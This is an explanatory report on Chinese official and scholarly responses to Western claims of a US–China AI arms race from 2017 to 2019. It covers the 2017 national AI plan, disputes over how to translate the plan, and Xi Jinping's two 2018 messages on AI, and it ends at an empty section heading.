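# Chinese official and scholarly responses to the claim of an AI arms race, 2017–2019

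## The claim China was answering, and who spoke for China

Between 2017 and 2019, American and European officials, think tanks and newspapers increasingly described the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race, and often as an arms race, between the United States and China. Chinese leaders, diplomats, military officers, journalists and scholars responded, and many rejected the idea of a race and called for cooperation. During the same period, the Chinese government pressed its ministries, companies and armed forces to develop AI quickly. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP), which aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030.

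It is hard to judge whether these positions contradict each other, because people used "race" for several different contests and because a decision of China's cabinet carries more weight than a column in a Beijing tabloid.

### Arms races and other races

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military capability in response to each other. The usual historical examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Michael Wallace proposed a stricter definition in 1979, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) applied it to AI. Under this definition, two or more states must raise their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, because of their military rivalry rather than for domestic reasons. They must also have roughly comparable capabilities and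 closely entangled foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth in defence spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25.

Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably qualified as rivals of this kind but failed the test on spending. The research service Bloomberg Government had found $5 billion of AI research and development in an American defence budget of more than $700 billion for 2020, or about 0.7 per cent. This is good evidence that AI was not driving the American military budget, but it is a share rather than a growth rate, and it covers only one of the two countries. An earlier count by the same service, which Axios reported in *On AI, Trump orders all hands on deck* (2019), showed the Pentagon's AI research spending rising from $1.4 billion to about $1.9 billion between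 2017 and 2019, or roughly 16 per cent a year. That rate would pass Wallace's threshold if it applied to the whole defence budget, but AI research was only a small part of it. Scharre also conceded that nobody can count AI systems as they count ships or missiles, and that other scholars set the threshold elsewhere or set none.

So a Chinese official who denied in 2018 that an AI arms race existed had a reasonable case, at least on the strict definition. Michael Griffin, then a US under secretary of defense, described the facts similarly that year while arguing for more American investment. He said that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was not yet in it.

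Most talk of an "AI race" was looser than this. Race framing means describing AI development as a zero-sum contest between states, in which one side's gain is the other's equal loss. The contest could be commercial, over whose companies sell the phones, cloud services and cameras; scientific, over who makes the breakthroughs and trains the best researchers; or military, over who first puts AI into weapons, intelligence work and command.

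These contests feed one another, which is partly why people treated them as one. Scharre pointed to the industrial revolution, when the early industrialisers turned their wealth into military power. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per head, while Russia's grew by 7 per cent. In *AI Competition Is Bigger Than the Military*, New America complained that the "arms race" conversation focused too much on arms, when the economic effects of AI might do more to shift power between states. It is also unclear what winning would mean. An analyst at the Carnegie Endowment (2019) noted that machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn patterns from data, is a set of tools and methods, and that being "better" at it as a nation has no obvious meaning. Harding, Turobov and colleagues were still disputing the zero-sum picture in *Reimagining the AI Arms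 Race* (2026).

The distinction matters when reading Chinese replies, because someone can deny a military race without denying commercial rivalry, or want Chinese companies to lead the world without calling for an arms build-up.

### The security dilemma

States can end up in something like an arms race without wanting one. In 1978 Robert Jervis described how this happens through the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Suppose one navy lets computers decide when to fire because they react faster than officers. A neighbouring navy whose officers still approve every shot now risks losing a battle before they have decided, so it automates too. Neither navy has gained on the other, and commanders on both sides have less control over a fight once it starts. Robert Work raised this worry as US deputy defense secretary, asking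 how the United States would respond if a rival's machines decided faster, even if they decided badly.

Scharre adopted Charles Glaser's qualification that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since it may deter an attack. The harm comes when the rival's response leaves both sides no better off, or worse off. A security dilemma requires neither aggressive intentions nor the spending growth that Wallace demanded, so Scharre thought it described US–China relations in AI better than "arms race" did. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, reached a similar view in *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, which judged the dilemma between the two countries already acute and warned that AI in weapons could lead each to hide more of its work from the other.

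Civilian policy showed a milder version of the same pattern. According to a Hoover Institution paper on the Chinese military and AI, the victory of Google's AlphaGo program at the board game Go in 2016 and the first American steps towards a national AI strategy helped push Beijing into strong state support for the technology. People in Washington then used China's plan to argue for an American one.

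### The statements from abroad, 2017 to 2019

On 3 February 2017 the New York Times published online John Markoff and Matthew Rosenberg's report *China Gains on the U.S. in the Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*. They meant "arms" literally, writing that the United States had lost its strategic monopoly on a technology that many people saw as the key to the next generation of warfare. The next day, *China looks to compete with U.S. on artificial intelligence* (Electronic Design, 2017) highlighted that Work had expected to find the best AI minds inside the Pentagon, but learned that they were at Facebook and Google and, increasingly, in China. A writer on the blog Strategic Study India (2017) went further and compared the race to the one against Nazi Germany for the atomic bomb.

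The Chinese plan came out later that year, as did a remark by Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The remark was often repeated in Western discussion. In April 2019, *Killer Apps*, an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, called Putin's view commonplace in the world's capitals, but argued that the arms race story was mistaken and created dangers of its own. Chinese journalists were following the Western discussion. Ge's report for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, *Is there a tech Cold War over AI between China and US?*, quoted Putin's line and a Western headline about the two countries "bracing for an AI showdown".

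On 2 January 2018 the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group ranked a "global tech cold war" third among its risks for the year. In *Risk 3*, Bremmer and Kupchan (2018) described a tight race for breakthroughs in AI and supercomputing, whose winner could dominate the coming decades economically and geopolitically. They also described a struggle for customers in Africa, India, Brazil and Europe, and a splitting of the internet into separate spheres. Despite the "cold war" label, the race they described was mostly scientific and commercial. They came closest to discussing weapons when they compared government security contracts to old-fashioned arms deals.

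On 11 February 2019, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It committed the government to sustaining America's scientific, technological and economic lead in AI, and required a plan within 120 days to protect that lead from "strategic competitors" and foreign adversaries. It also promised more collaboration with foreign partners and allies. The order does not mention China or a race, but American reporters connected it to China. Axios linked the order to the trade war with China and Beijing's bid to lead in the most important new technologies, and noted that Trump had set aside no new money.

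The United States made three further moves in the autumn of 2019. On 7 October the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on a list that bars most American trade with them, citing suspected human rights abuses in Xinjiang. They included the AI companies iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu. On 31 October the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, published principles for the ethical use of AI. On 4 November the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence sent Congress an interim report on the state of American AI. Chinese commentators grouped these moves together, although the trade restrictions were not an argument about a race.

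### Who speaks with authority in China

Foreign reporters often attribute statements to "Chinese state media" as if all the outlets spoke with one voice. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) gives an example. After Trump, as president-elect, took a phone call from Taiwan's president, a Guardian headline reported that state media wanted China to plan to take Taiwan by force, but the source was an editorial in the Global Times, a mass-market tabloid. According to Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of China, the authority of a comment depends on its issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy.

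The leaders of the Communist Party and the State Council have the most authority, and their speeches and plans bind the officials below them. Statements from the Foreign Ministry and the Defence Ministry are also official, but an answer to a reporter at a routine press conference ranks low among official statements. Swaine's *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot* examined how China responded to the Obama administration's turn towards Asia in 2011 and 2012. It found only a handful of authoritative or nearly authoritative comments, compared with about a hundred pieces without official authority in the main Party, military and government media. The ministries were restrained and at times conciliatory, while newspaper writers and military analysts were much harsher. The paper was not about AI, but the pattern it found suggests that an angry newspaper column may not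 reflect government policy.

An editorial in the People's Daily carries high authority, because the paper belongs to the Party's Central Committee. Its articles under the pen name Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the centre", are harder to classify. Swaine first classed them as close to authoritative but later decided they were at best among the more prominent unofficial commentary.

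Statements from China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also vary in authority. The Central Military Commission commands the PLA, and a commentary from the commission's Joint Staff Department on the use of AI in command, of the kind the Hoover paper describes, comes close to an institutional position. A theory of future war by a professor at the National University of Defense Technology contributes to a debate, even when the professor is a military officer.

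The Chinese state owns CGTN, the English-language China Daily and the news agency Xinhua. In February 2020 the US State Department formally classed these three and two other outlets as operatives of the Chinese state, as Ding recounts in *Telling Real News from Propaganda*. State ownership does not make every commentary they carry a government position, and Swaine counted signed articles in Xinhua and even in the People's Daily as unofficial.

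Experts disagree somewhat about the Global Times. Miller held that nothing in it is authoritative in any meaningful sense, since it is a commercial paper and does not represent its parent, the People's Daily. The Australian Institute of International Affairs, in *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"*, agreed that the paper has to finance itself but added that the propaganda system uses it to send deliberately vague signals. Both views can be true. An editorial in the paper may be a signal, but outsiders cannot tell which ones are, so an editorial is weak evidence for any particular policy.

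The most useful cautions on AI itself come from researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who searched the Chinese-language web for reactions to the American moves of autumn 2019. Two of the critics they found seemed to have official standing. Li Zheng worked at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to China's main intelligence agency, and wrote in the Beijing News, which the city's propaganda department publishes. Yang Yuze was a columnist for the Changjiang Daily, the official newspaper of the Party committee in Wuhan. CSET warned that neither article necessarily gave the Party's consensus view. The Beijing News is a commercial paper despite its publisher. Editorials and "staff commentator" pieces in the Changjiang Daily convey the views of Wuhan's leaders, not the national leadership, but Yang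 wrote under his own name.

Commercial media were the most vocal on some subjects. CSET's researchers found no editorials in official Party outlets on the November 2019 interim report, while technology portals and business sites discussed it at length.

The unofficial material is still useful. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist at Cornell University, told The China Project that such pieces give day-to-day insight into the limits of acceptable debate and into domestic pressures that the government has chosen to let people voice. A scholar's signed article shows what a well-placed person could say in public, but it doesn't show that the leadership agreed.

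### Four possible answers

One reply to the claim of an AI arms race is that there is no race. Xinhua's March 2018 commentary *AI development needs global cooperation, not China-phobia* challenged Eurasia Group by name. It accepted that the two countries were competing for breakthroughs and rejected only the framing of that competition as a winner-take-all race.

Another reply is that the United States is causing an AI arms race that has begun or soon will. A commentary for CGTN, *Think Trump's unfair AI initiative first before bashing China*, attributed Western talk of rivalry to a "Cold War mentality", a standard Chinese official criticism of policies that treat another state as an enemy.

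Another possible reply is that an arms race is a danger and that states should act together to prevent it. CNAS (2019) reported in February that Chinese officials had begun to say this at several diplomatic meetings, and to raise the possibility of new norms and perhaps arms control. This reply does not require blaming any state. One would expect it from somebody who took the security dilemma seriously, though a government that feared falling behind might say the same.

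The remaining reply is that there is competition and China should lead. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, director of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, called military AI a "rare strategic opportunity" for China to leap ahead through innovation. In Chinese policy language, a strategic opportunity is a period or a technology that lets the country advance quickly if it acts in time.

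One person could consistently give several of these replies, denying a winner-take-all contest in business, fearing one in weapons and hoping to lead in science. A call for restraint in military AI is much harder to reconcile with a call to overtake others in it, and Liu was talking about the armed forces.

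## The 2017 national AI plan and the language of opportunity

The State Council also wrote of a "strategic opportunity", but one for the whole country. The AIDP opens with its aims, which are to seize the major strategic opportunity in AI, build a first-mover advantage and speed up China's rise as a power in science and technology. The State Council addressed the plan to Chinese officials, though many foreigners took it as an announcement to the world.

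### Instructions to ministries and provinces

In its covering notice to *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the Chinese text of the AIDP, the State Council told provincial governments, its ministries and the institutions directly under it to carry out the plan conscientiously. The notice is dated 8 July and marked for public release, and the State Council published it on 20 July.

Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, explained the plan's origins at a briefing the next day, according to a transcript from the State Council Information Office (2017). In July 2016 the engineer Xu Kuangdi and other senior academicians proposed a major national AI research programme, and the leadership quickly agreed. Li's ministry, the national planning commission and the Chinese Academy of Engineering drafted the plan under a vice premier, with several hundred experts taking part. The Politburo Standing Committee,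 the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, approved it. Li said that President Xi Jinping had repeatedly given instructions on AI and had told officials to get ahead early.

Despite that authority, not every sentence in the plan is a precise commitment. The standard English version is DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), from a project that translates Chinese technology policy. Its four translators also published their own readings of the plan. In one of these, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a list for Santa Claus, with many wishes and little on how to fulfil them beyond spending money. He thought some phrases were there only to avoid conflict in a bureaucracy that needs consensus. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster argued that the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was waning, had driven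 the plan and linked AI to almost every other notable research programme. The plan placed its implementation office inside that ministry.

A ministry in that position has good reason to describe AI as a contest that China must not neglect, so some of the competitive language was probably meant to attract money and attention. Creemers warned against dismissing the plan for that reason, because officials had spent real political capital on it and would back it with considerable resources.

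Other ministries soon took up the same language. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's three-year plan, *促进新一代人工智能产业发展三年行动计划* (2017), also called for seizing a historic opportunity, mainly to modernise manufacturing. The Ministry of Education told provincial education departments that the purpose of its *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018) was to implement the AIDP. For local officials, "seize the opportunity" meant starting projects soon, and Sheehan (2018), in *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works*, thought that the messy work of 31 provinces and hundreds of cities mattered most.

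### What the competitive language means

The plan's second heading under "The Strategic Situation" calls AI "a new focus of international competition". In that passage, the plan says that major developed countries are treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and national security, and are rushing out plans for technology, talent and standards. It says that China's own security and competitive situation has become more complex, so China must plan AI at the national level and take the strategic initiative.

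In DigiChina's translation, both the developed countries and China want to seize "the initiative", but the Chinese text uses a different term for each. The developed countries want *zhudaoquan*, which is closer to a leading or dominant role, while China wants *zhanlüe zhudong*, the strategic initiative. The drafters therefore attributed a somewhat stronger aim to other countries than to their own. They also presented China as responding to what others had begun, which is how governments in a security dilemma usually see themselves.

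"First-mover advantage" is a business strategy term for the benefit a company gets from entering a market or mastering a technology before its rivals. The plan applies it to a country. "Commanding heights" (*zhigaodian*) originally meant the high ground from which an army controls the land around it, but Chinese officials use it for the leading position in any decisive technology. The phrase appears in the plan's goals for 2030 and in a general instruction that China should be ahead in theory, hold the commanding heights in technology and keep applications safe and controllable.

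"Leapfrog development" assumes that a country that is behind in one generation of a technology may catch up or overtake when the next arrives, because the leaders' experience and equipment then count for less. This is why the words "new generation" in the plan's title matter. At the briefing, Li contrasted earlier AI, which worked with knowledge that people had written down, with new systems that learn from large amounts of data. He called the change a leap to a new stage, not a straight-line extension of earlier digital technology. The plan lists fields in which China had begun to acquire the ability to make such a leap, including adaptive learning, reasoning and swarm intelligence, in which many people or machines solve problems together. PLA officers applied the idea of leapfrogging to weapons.

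Several of these terms do describe a contest for position, since not every country can move first or hold the high ground. But they concern science, industry and national power in general, and the drafters did not discuss an arms race. The plan does not use the Chinese term for one, *junbei jingsai*, or name any rival country. *Jingsai* on its own, meaning a race or contest, appears only in a passage encouraging AI competitions to interest the public in science.

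### The goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The State Council set three dates, each with an aim for the technology and minimum sizes for the industry.

| By | Aim for Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and applications in step with the world's advanced level | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
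| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading overall | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

*China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030*, a CGTN report by Wang (2017), gives the core industry targets for 2020 and 2025 as about $22 billion and $59 billion at the exchange rates of the time. The State Council's *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), an official English summary from the day the plan was published, converts 1 trillion yuan to about $148 billion.

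The plan's first target, an AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, required the fastest growth. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) cited a research firm's estimate that the industry was worth 15.2 billion yuan in 2017. To meet the target, it would have to grow tenfold in three years, more than doubling every year. The later targets would then require growth of roughly 20 per cent a year.

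China could succeed on these measures without another country failing, since the Chinese and American industries could both grow tenfold. The aims for technology are different, because "world-leading" is a comparison with other countries. The plan also called for ethical norms in some areas by 2020, and for an initial body of AI law and the ability to assess and control the safety of AI systems by 2025.

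### National defence in the plan

The plan refers to defence throughout, though it sets no targets for military spending or weapons. Its guiding principle is to integrate AI more deeply with the economy, society and national defence. It lists defence among the fields in which China should use AI widely by 2025, and one of its six main tasks is "military-civil integration", the sharing of technology and resources between the armed forces and the civilian economy.

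The 2017 plan covers military-civil integration in a single paragraph. It called for AI to support military command and decision-making, war-gaming and defence equipment. (DigiChina translated the Chinese term for war-gaming literally, as "military deduction".) It also called for regular contact between universities, companies and military manufacturers, encouraged strong civilian researchers to join major defence projects, and sought the rapid adoption of new AI technology in defence. Military technology was also to be used in civilian products.

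The State Council told foreign readers in its English summary that China should apply AI to "military command, equipment and drills", but officials gave military uses less prominence when they presented the plan. At the briefing, Li listed the six tasks but described the military one as strengthening AI's support for national security. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) did not mention Chinese military uses, and neither did the China Daily's report on the briefing.

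Elsa Kania, another of the DigiChina translators, expected the PLA to use the plan's resources to prepare for "intelligentized" warfare, the PLA's term for a stage of war in which AI is central. Kania added that moving civilian breakthroughs into military use might not be straightforward. Creemers thought foreign observers had overemphasised the military goal, which was one of several, including dealing with the health costs of an ageing population and traffic in large cities.

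The length of the military passage supports Creemers's view of the plan's priorities, but the plan is still not a civilian one. In July 2017 China's cabinet publicly ordered officials to help build military AI, and later Chinese statements against an arms race have to be read with that order in mind. However, the plan does not indicate how much the PLA would spend, or whether it would spend faster in response to the United States. An arms race in the strict sense depends on both.

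### The gap, the risks and the offers to cooperate

The plan said that China ranked second in the world in AI papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition, but it was frank about the country's weaknesses. China lacked major original results, had far fewer top researchers than it needed, and was well behind the developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms, and advanced chips and software. The Chinese text describes the gap in these areas as fairly large. Of the two full English translations, DigiChina's mentions a gap without giving its size, while the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' version of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) refers to "huge gaps".

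Li was equally direct, calling the severe shortage of AI professionals the biggest gap between China and the world's leaders in the field, according to *Push for AI to strengthen global links*, the China Daily's report on the briefing (Zhang, 2017). These admissions make the plan look less like a boast, but they are consistent with its competitive language, because officials who want to leapfrog other countries have to concede that they are behind.

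The plan's drafters also warned that AI was a disruptive technology that could change employment, disturb law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. They wanted officials to prevent harm and keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable", and told regulators to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. The phrase about international norms is the closest they came to discussing the risk of war, and they did not develop it. They saw AI as a threat to order but also wanted to use it to detect changes in the public's mood and help maintain social stability.

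One of the plan's four basic principles is openness. It calls for open-source sharing, in which developers publish their code for others to use and change, and for companies, universities and users to innovate together. Under the same principle, the plan calls for military-civil integration, which includes sharing technology with the army, and for an active part in global AI research and governance.

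The most specific offers of cooperation come in the chapters on resources and safeguards. The government would:

- support Chinese companies in working with leading foreign universities and research teams, and in buying or investing in foreign firms;
- encourage foreign AI companies to open research centres in China;
- build joint research centres under the Belt and Road programme, China's scheme for investment and infrastructure abroad;
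- promote international AI organisations and write standards jointly with other countries;
- take part in global governance, study common problems such as the safety of robots, and deepen cooperation on AI laws and international rules.

Much of this served China's own development. Kania pointed out that the plan treats foreign companies and researchers as "international innovation resources" for China to draw on while it builds its own abilities. Kania also expected the plan's encouragement of foreign acquisitions to cause friction. Americans were already debating whether to screen Chinese investment in Silicon Valley more strictly. The plan also encourages Chinese firms to lead the writing of international standards, partly to help sell their products abroad.

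Most governments cooperate because they expect to gain from it, so self-interest does not make the offers insincere. The vagueness of the clause on international rules is a more serious limitation. It covers safety and ethics but does not commit China to any particular agreement or mention weapons. The clause shows that support for AI cooperation was already part of domestic policy in 2017, before American alarm about the plan had grown, but it cannot show that China wanted limits on military AI.

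### "A" centre or "the" centre

At the briefing, held within a day of the plan's publication, a reporter from Phoenix Television, a Hong Kong broadcaster, asked what the plan meant for challenging America's dominant position in AI. Li replied that China had not issued it to challenge any country, and had based it on trends in technology and on China's own economic and social needs. When a Financial Times reporter asked what Google and Amazon might contribute, Li said that leading foreign companies were welcome to take part.

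Much of the later argument turned on one phrase in the goals for 2030. DigiChina's translators wrote that China would become "the world's primary AI innovation center". In November 2019, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who headed a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, told a forum in Beijing that foreigners had misread the plan. The text of the speech, Fu (2020), in *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言*, appeared in Chinese and English. Fu argued that Americans had come to treat technology as a field of strategic rivalry because they feared that China meant to dominate AI, and that this fear came partly from the misreading. China wanted to become one of the world's innovation centres, "not 'the' only and exclusive center". Fu drew a practical lesson too, that China should publish proper translations with its major documents and correct misunderstandings quickly. (Most of the speech made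 a broader case for cooperation with the United States.)

The Chinese phrase 世界主要人工智能创新中心 (*shijie zhuyao rengong zhineng chuangxin zhongxin*) reads word for word as "world main artificial intelligence innovation centre". Chinese has no articles, and its nouns do not usually change form in the plural, so a translator into English generally has to choose between "a" and "the", and between "centre" and "centres".

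The word *zhuyao* is difficult to translate because it can mean "main" or "major", and the plan uses it both ways. In the passage on international competition, *shijie zhuyao* describes the developed countries, and DigiChina translated it as "the world's major". In the goal for 2025, AI is to become the *zhuyao* force behind industrial upgrading, where "the main driving force" is the natural translation. The drafters did not add *zhiyi* ("one of") or *weiyi* ("only"), either of which would have removed the ambiguity. Fu used *zhiyi* when explaining the phrase in Chinese.

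On balance, "a major centre" is the better translation, though "the world's primary centre" is possible. The closest parallel in the plan is the phrase about developed countries, which opens with the same two words and clearly refers to more than one country. The Chinese wording does not support a claim to exclusive control. The European Chamber's *China's AI Ambitions* went well beyond it in describing the target as making China "the dominant global player", as did Global Trade Alert's *China State Council released plan to nurture artificial intelligence (AI) industry* with "unquestioned world leader".

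Fu's account of how the misunderstanding arose is weaker, because English versions close to Fu's own were available immediately. The State Council's summary used "a global innovation center" on the day of publication, and Zhang (2017), in *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence*, used "an innovation center" in the China Daily that evening. Xinhua wrote "a major center" two days later. Not all foreign reporters chose "the". AP's *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030* used "a 'leading world center'", while Wang, writing for China's state broadcaster with material from Reuters, used "the world's premier AI innovation center". Fu was right that the government should have provided a full translation rather than a summary, but Chinese and foreign journalists were both inconsistent in their wording.

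Whether the 2030 goal is translated as "a" or "the" major center does not settle how ambitious the plan is. The same sentence calls for Chinese theory, technology and applications to reach a world-leading level overall, and the next paragraph calls for China to occupy the commanding heights. Elsewhere the plan refers to leading the world in new AI trends. In the English text of Fu's speech, the aim for 2030 becomes to "move to the forefront", which is milder than the "world-leading" of the Chinese. Xinhua, by contrast, used "a major center" and "leading the world" in one sentence, so an American who had read only its version would still have concluded that China wanted to lead.

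### Kerry on the announcement

John Kerry, the former US secretary of state, had drawn the same conclusion at a conference in May 2019 (The Star, *In 2019 AI became a political, human rights and trade issue*, 2019). Soo's *China declaring AI ambitions wasn’t ‘wisest decision’ as it alarmed the US* reported from the event in Paris that Kerry said AlphaGo had "lit a fire under China" by beating the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie in May 2017. Xi had then announced that China would lead the world in AI. Kerry thought it would have been smarter to pursue this goal without announcing it, "because the announcement was heard in Washington and elsewhere".

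Kerry got some of the history wrong. The State Council issued the plan, and by Li's account the proposal behind it dated from July 2016, ten months before Ke Jie's defeat. The remark is more useful as evidence of how Americans reacted. Kerry had left office and was warning against a new cold war, so he was not trying to stir up fear of China. By his account, China's declared wish to lead had alarmed Washington, and that wish did not depend on whether China would be "a" centre or "the" centre. In their POLITICO article that July, *‘We are being outspent. We are being outpaced’*, Scola and Savage likewise described a plan to become the world leader, and asked whether another Sputnik moment was near, a shock like the Soviet satellite launch of 1957.

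Kerry's advice would have been hard to follow. The State Council wanted thousands of local officials, companies and investors to act, and the plan's last section orders them to publicise progress in AI and win public support for it. A secret plan could not have achieved either aim. If word of it had leaked, Americans would probably have trusted China's intentions even less.

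## Xi Jinping's two messages on AI in autumn 2018

In a letter to a conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2018, fourteen months after the State Council published its AI plan, Xi Jinping offered to share the benefits of AI with other countries. On 31 October he told the Politburo, the 25 officials at the top of the Communist Party, that China must occupy the high ground in AI and keep the core technologies in its own hands. Both messages came from China's most senior leader, so the speaker's rank cannot explain the difference between them.

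### The letter to Shanghai

Several ministries and the Shanghai government organised the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which drew guests from nearly 40 countries and regions, including executives from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Xi did not attend, and Li Qiang, the Party secretary of Shanghai, read Xi's letter aloud. Xi gave the conference's keynote in July 2026, which Xinhua published as *Full text* (Xi 2026).

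SHEITC's *President Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018), an account from a Shanghai government commission, summarises most of the letter. Xi wrote that AI was booming around the world and raised new questions about law, security, employment, ethics and governance. He said countries needed to deepen their cooperation to grasp the opportunity and deal with these questions. China was willing to work with them to promote development, protect security and share the results, and Xi named technology, data and markets for applications as areas for exchange. He did not say which technology or data China would share, or on what terms.

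The letter uses the AIDP's word "opportunity", but describes countries grasping it together. Xinhua's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018) prints the Chinese text beside an English version, and the Chinese verb is *bawo hao*, "to grasp well". In the AIDP, the State Council had used *qiangzhua*, which is closer to "rush to seize".

Vice Premier Liu He, who was also China's chief negotiator in the trade war with the United States, gave a conciliatory speech at the opening. According to South China Morning Post's *China urges AI elites to unite in ‘global village’*, he called countries "members of a global village" who should respect one another, and invited foreign companies into China's "immense market". China Economic Review's *China appeals for international cooperation on AI research* quoted him calling cross-border cooperation "inevitable", and contrasted his tone with that of earlier officials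 who had wanted China to lead the world.

The policy had changed less than the tone. He Wei (2018) reported in the China Daily article *Nation aims to boost AI to benefit world* that Liu also promised to encourage "zero to one" research, meaning work that creates something new. Liu's promise of stronger intellectual property protection touched on one of Washington's main complaints in the trade war.

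Tang Xiao'ou, co-founder of the AI company SenseTime, mixed the same two themes. Tang told the conference that the Pacific was big enough for both Chinese and American AI, rejecting the zero-sum picture. But the China Daily also quoted Tang as saying that a new academic alliance, which included the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Tsinghua University, was part of an effort to close China's gap in top talent and achieve "AI supremacy".

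Officials in Shanghai treated the letter as an instruction to develop AI faster. After reading it out, Li said that it had shown the direction and that the city should build "highlands" of AI innovation and talent. Two days after the opening, the local newspaper Wenhui Daily (2018) listed faster breakthroughs in core technology as the first of four priorities for the city. The next day it ran a signed article on the letter, with a headline calling for the building of a "Shanghai high ground" and the joint promotion of AI for the benefit of humankind.

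### The Politburo session

At a Politburo study session, an expert lectures to the members and the general secretary gives a speech. The lecturer on 31 October was Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who also sat on the committee advising the government on the AIDP. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives Xinhua's Chinese report of the session in full and cites the scholar Yiyi Lu on the purpose of such meetings. They inform the leaders, help build agreement among them and, when the speech is published, send signals to lower officials.

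Xi told the Politburo that AI would affect whether China could seize the opportunities of a new technological and industrial revolution. He called it a means of gaining the initiative in global science and technology competition, and a resource for leapfrog development. (The Chinese verb for "gaining", *yingde*, can also mean "winning".) He said China should be in the front ranks of AI theory and hold the "high ground" in critical and core AI technologies. (DigiChina uses "high ground" to translate *zhigaodian*, the term translated as "commanding heights" in the AIDP.) He also told officials to attend to China's weaknesses and make sure that core AI technologies were "firmly grasped in our own hands".

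Much of the speech concerned ordinary domestic policy. Xi wanted AI used in manufacturing, schools, hospitals, care for the elderly, city government and public security, including policing. He also asked for research on the legal, ethical and social problems of AI. In Xinhua's report, Xi does not mention the United States, the armed forces or an arms race. But the Politburo had just met to discuss how to handle the expected economic damage from the trade war, according to the South China Morning Post's *Develop and control*.

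### The messages side by side

| Theme | Letter, 17 September | Politburo speech, 31 October |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Countries should deepen it; China offers exchanges in technology, data and markets | No mention of cooperation with other countries |
| Leadership | No mention | Front ranks in theory, high ground in core technologies, the initiative in global competition |
| Self-reliance | No mention | Core technologies in China's own hands |
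| Safety | Countries protect security together and discuss law, jobs and ethics | China prevents risks, protects national security and writes its own laws and ethical rules |
| Benefits at home | Better growth, public services and city management | The same, in much more detail |

On safety, the two messages share more vocabulary than substance. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the letter describes it as something that countries protect together. Xi told the Politburo that AI must be "secure, reliable, and controllable", in a sentence about the interests of the people and national security. "Controllable" is also ambiguous. It can mean that people can control what a system does or, as in the common phrase "independent and controllable", that foreigners cannot cut off or interfere with the technology. A foreign diplomat could not tell from either message which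 dangers China wanted to discuss.

The tension between the two messages is clearest in the three things the September letter offered to exchange: data, markets and technology. In October, Xi told the Politburo that China should make full use of its vast quantities of data and its huge market, which he described as national advantages, and he wanted to keep technology in Chinese hands. The offers may still have been genuine, since a country can let foreign firms sell in its market and run joint research projects while making its own most important chips. But the October speech would give an official deciding whether to share a valuable dataset a reason to refuse, while the September letter would offer only general encouragement to share it.

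Some of the contrast comes from the occasions, since a host congratulating foreign guests does not usually talk of overtaking them, and a leader instructing officials has less need to mention foreigners. Xinhua's report is also a summary, so it may have left out something Xi said about cooperation. Such reports can cover the subject, though. The official report on the Politburo's second AI session, in 2025, devoted its whole final paragraph to international engagement, as Helen Toner of CSET pointed out in DigiChina's *Forum*.

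The Chinese press covered the speech prominently, so the letter and the speech cannot be divided into a message for foreigners and a secret one for the Party. Xinhua reported the speech on the day of the session, and the South China Morning Post ran a story in English. On 24 November the leaders of China's legislature met to study the speech and stressed the need for leapfrog development in AI, according to Xinhua's English-language report *Senior legislators discuss legislative work to foster, regulate AI development* (2018). Xi also spoke publicly about self-reliance. On 26 September, nine days after the letter, he said on a tour of Heilongjiang province that protectionism was forcing China to rely on itself and that this was "not a bad thing". China Daily published the remark in English in *Xi stresses nation's self-reliance*.

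Xinhua published the main sentences of the letter in English, but DigiChina noted that official media still gave much less detail about the Politburo session in English than in Chinese. Brookings (2021) found a stronger case in Chinese writing about the internet. The ambition to become a "cyber great power" appeared only once in six years of remarks by Foreign Ministry spokespeople, and Brookings concluded that Beijing deliberately plays down its ambitions to foreign audiences. The AI speech fits a mild form of that pattern, because foreigners who did not read Chinese got less of the message and got it later.

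### ZTE and the argument for self-reliance

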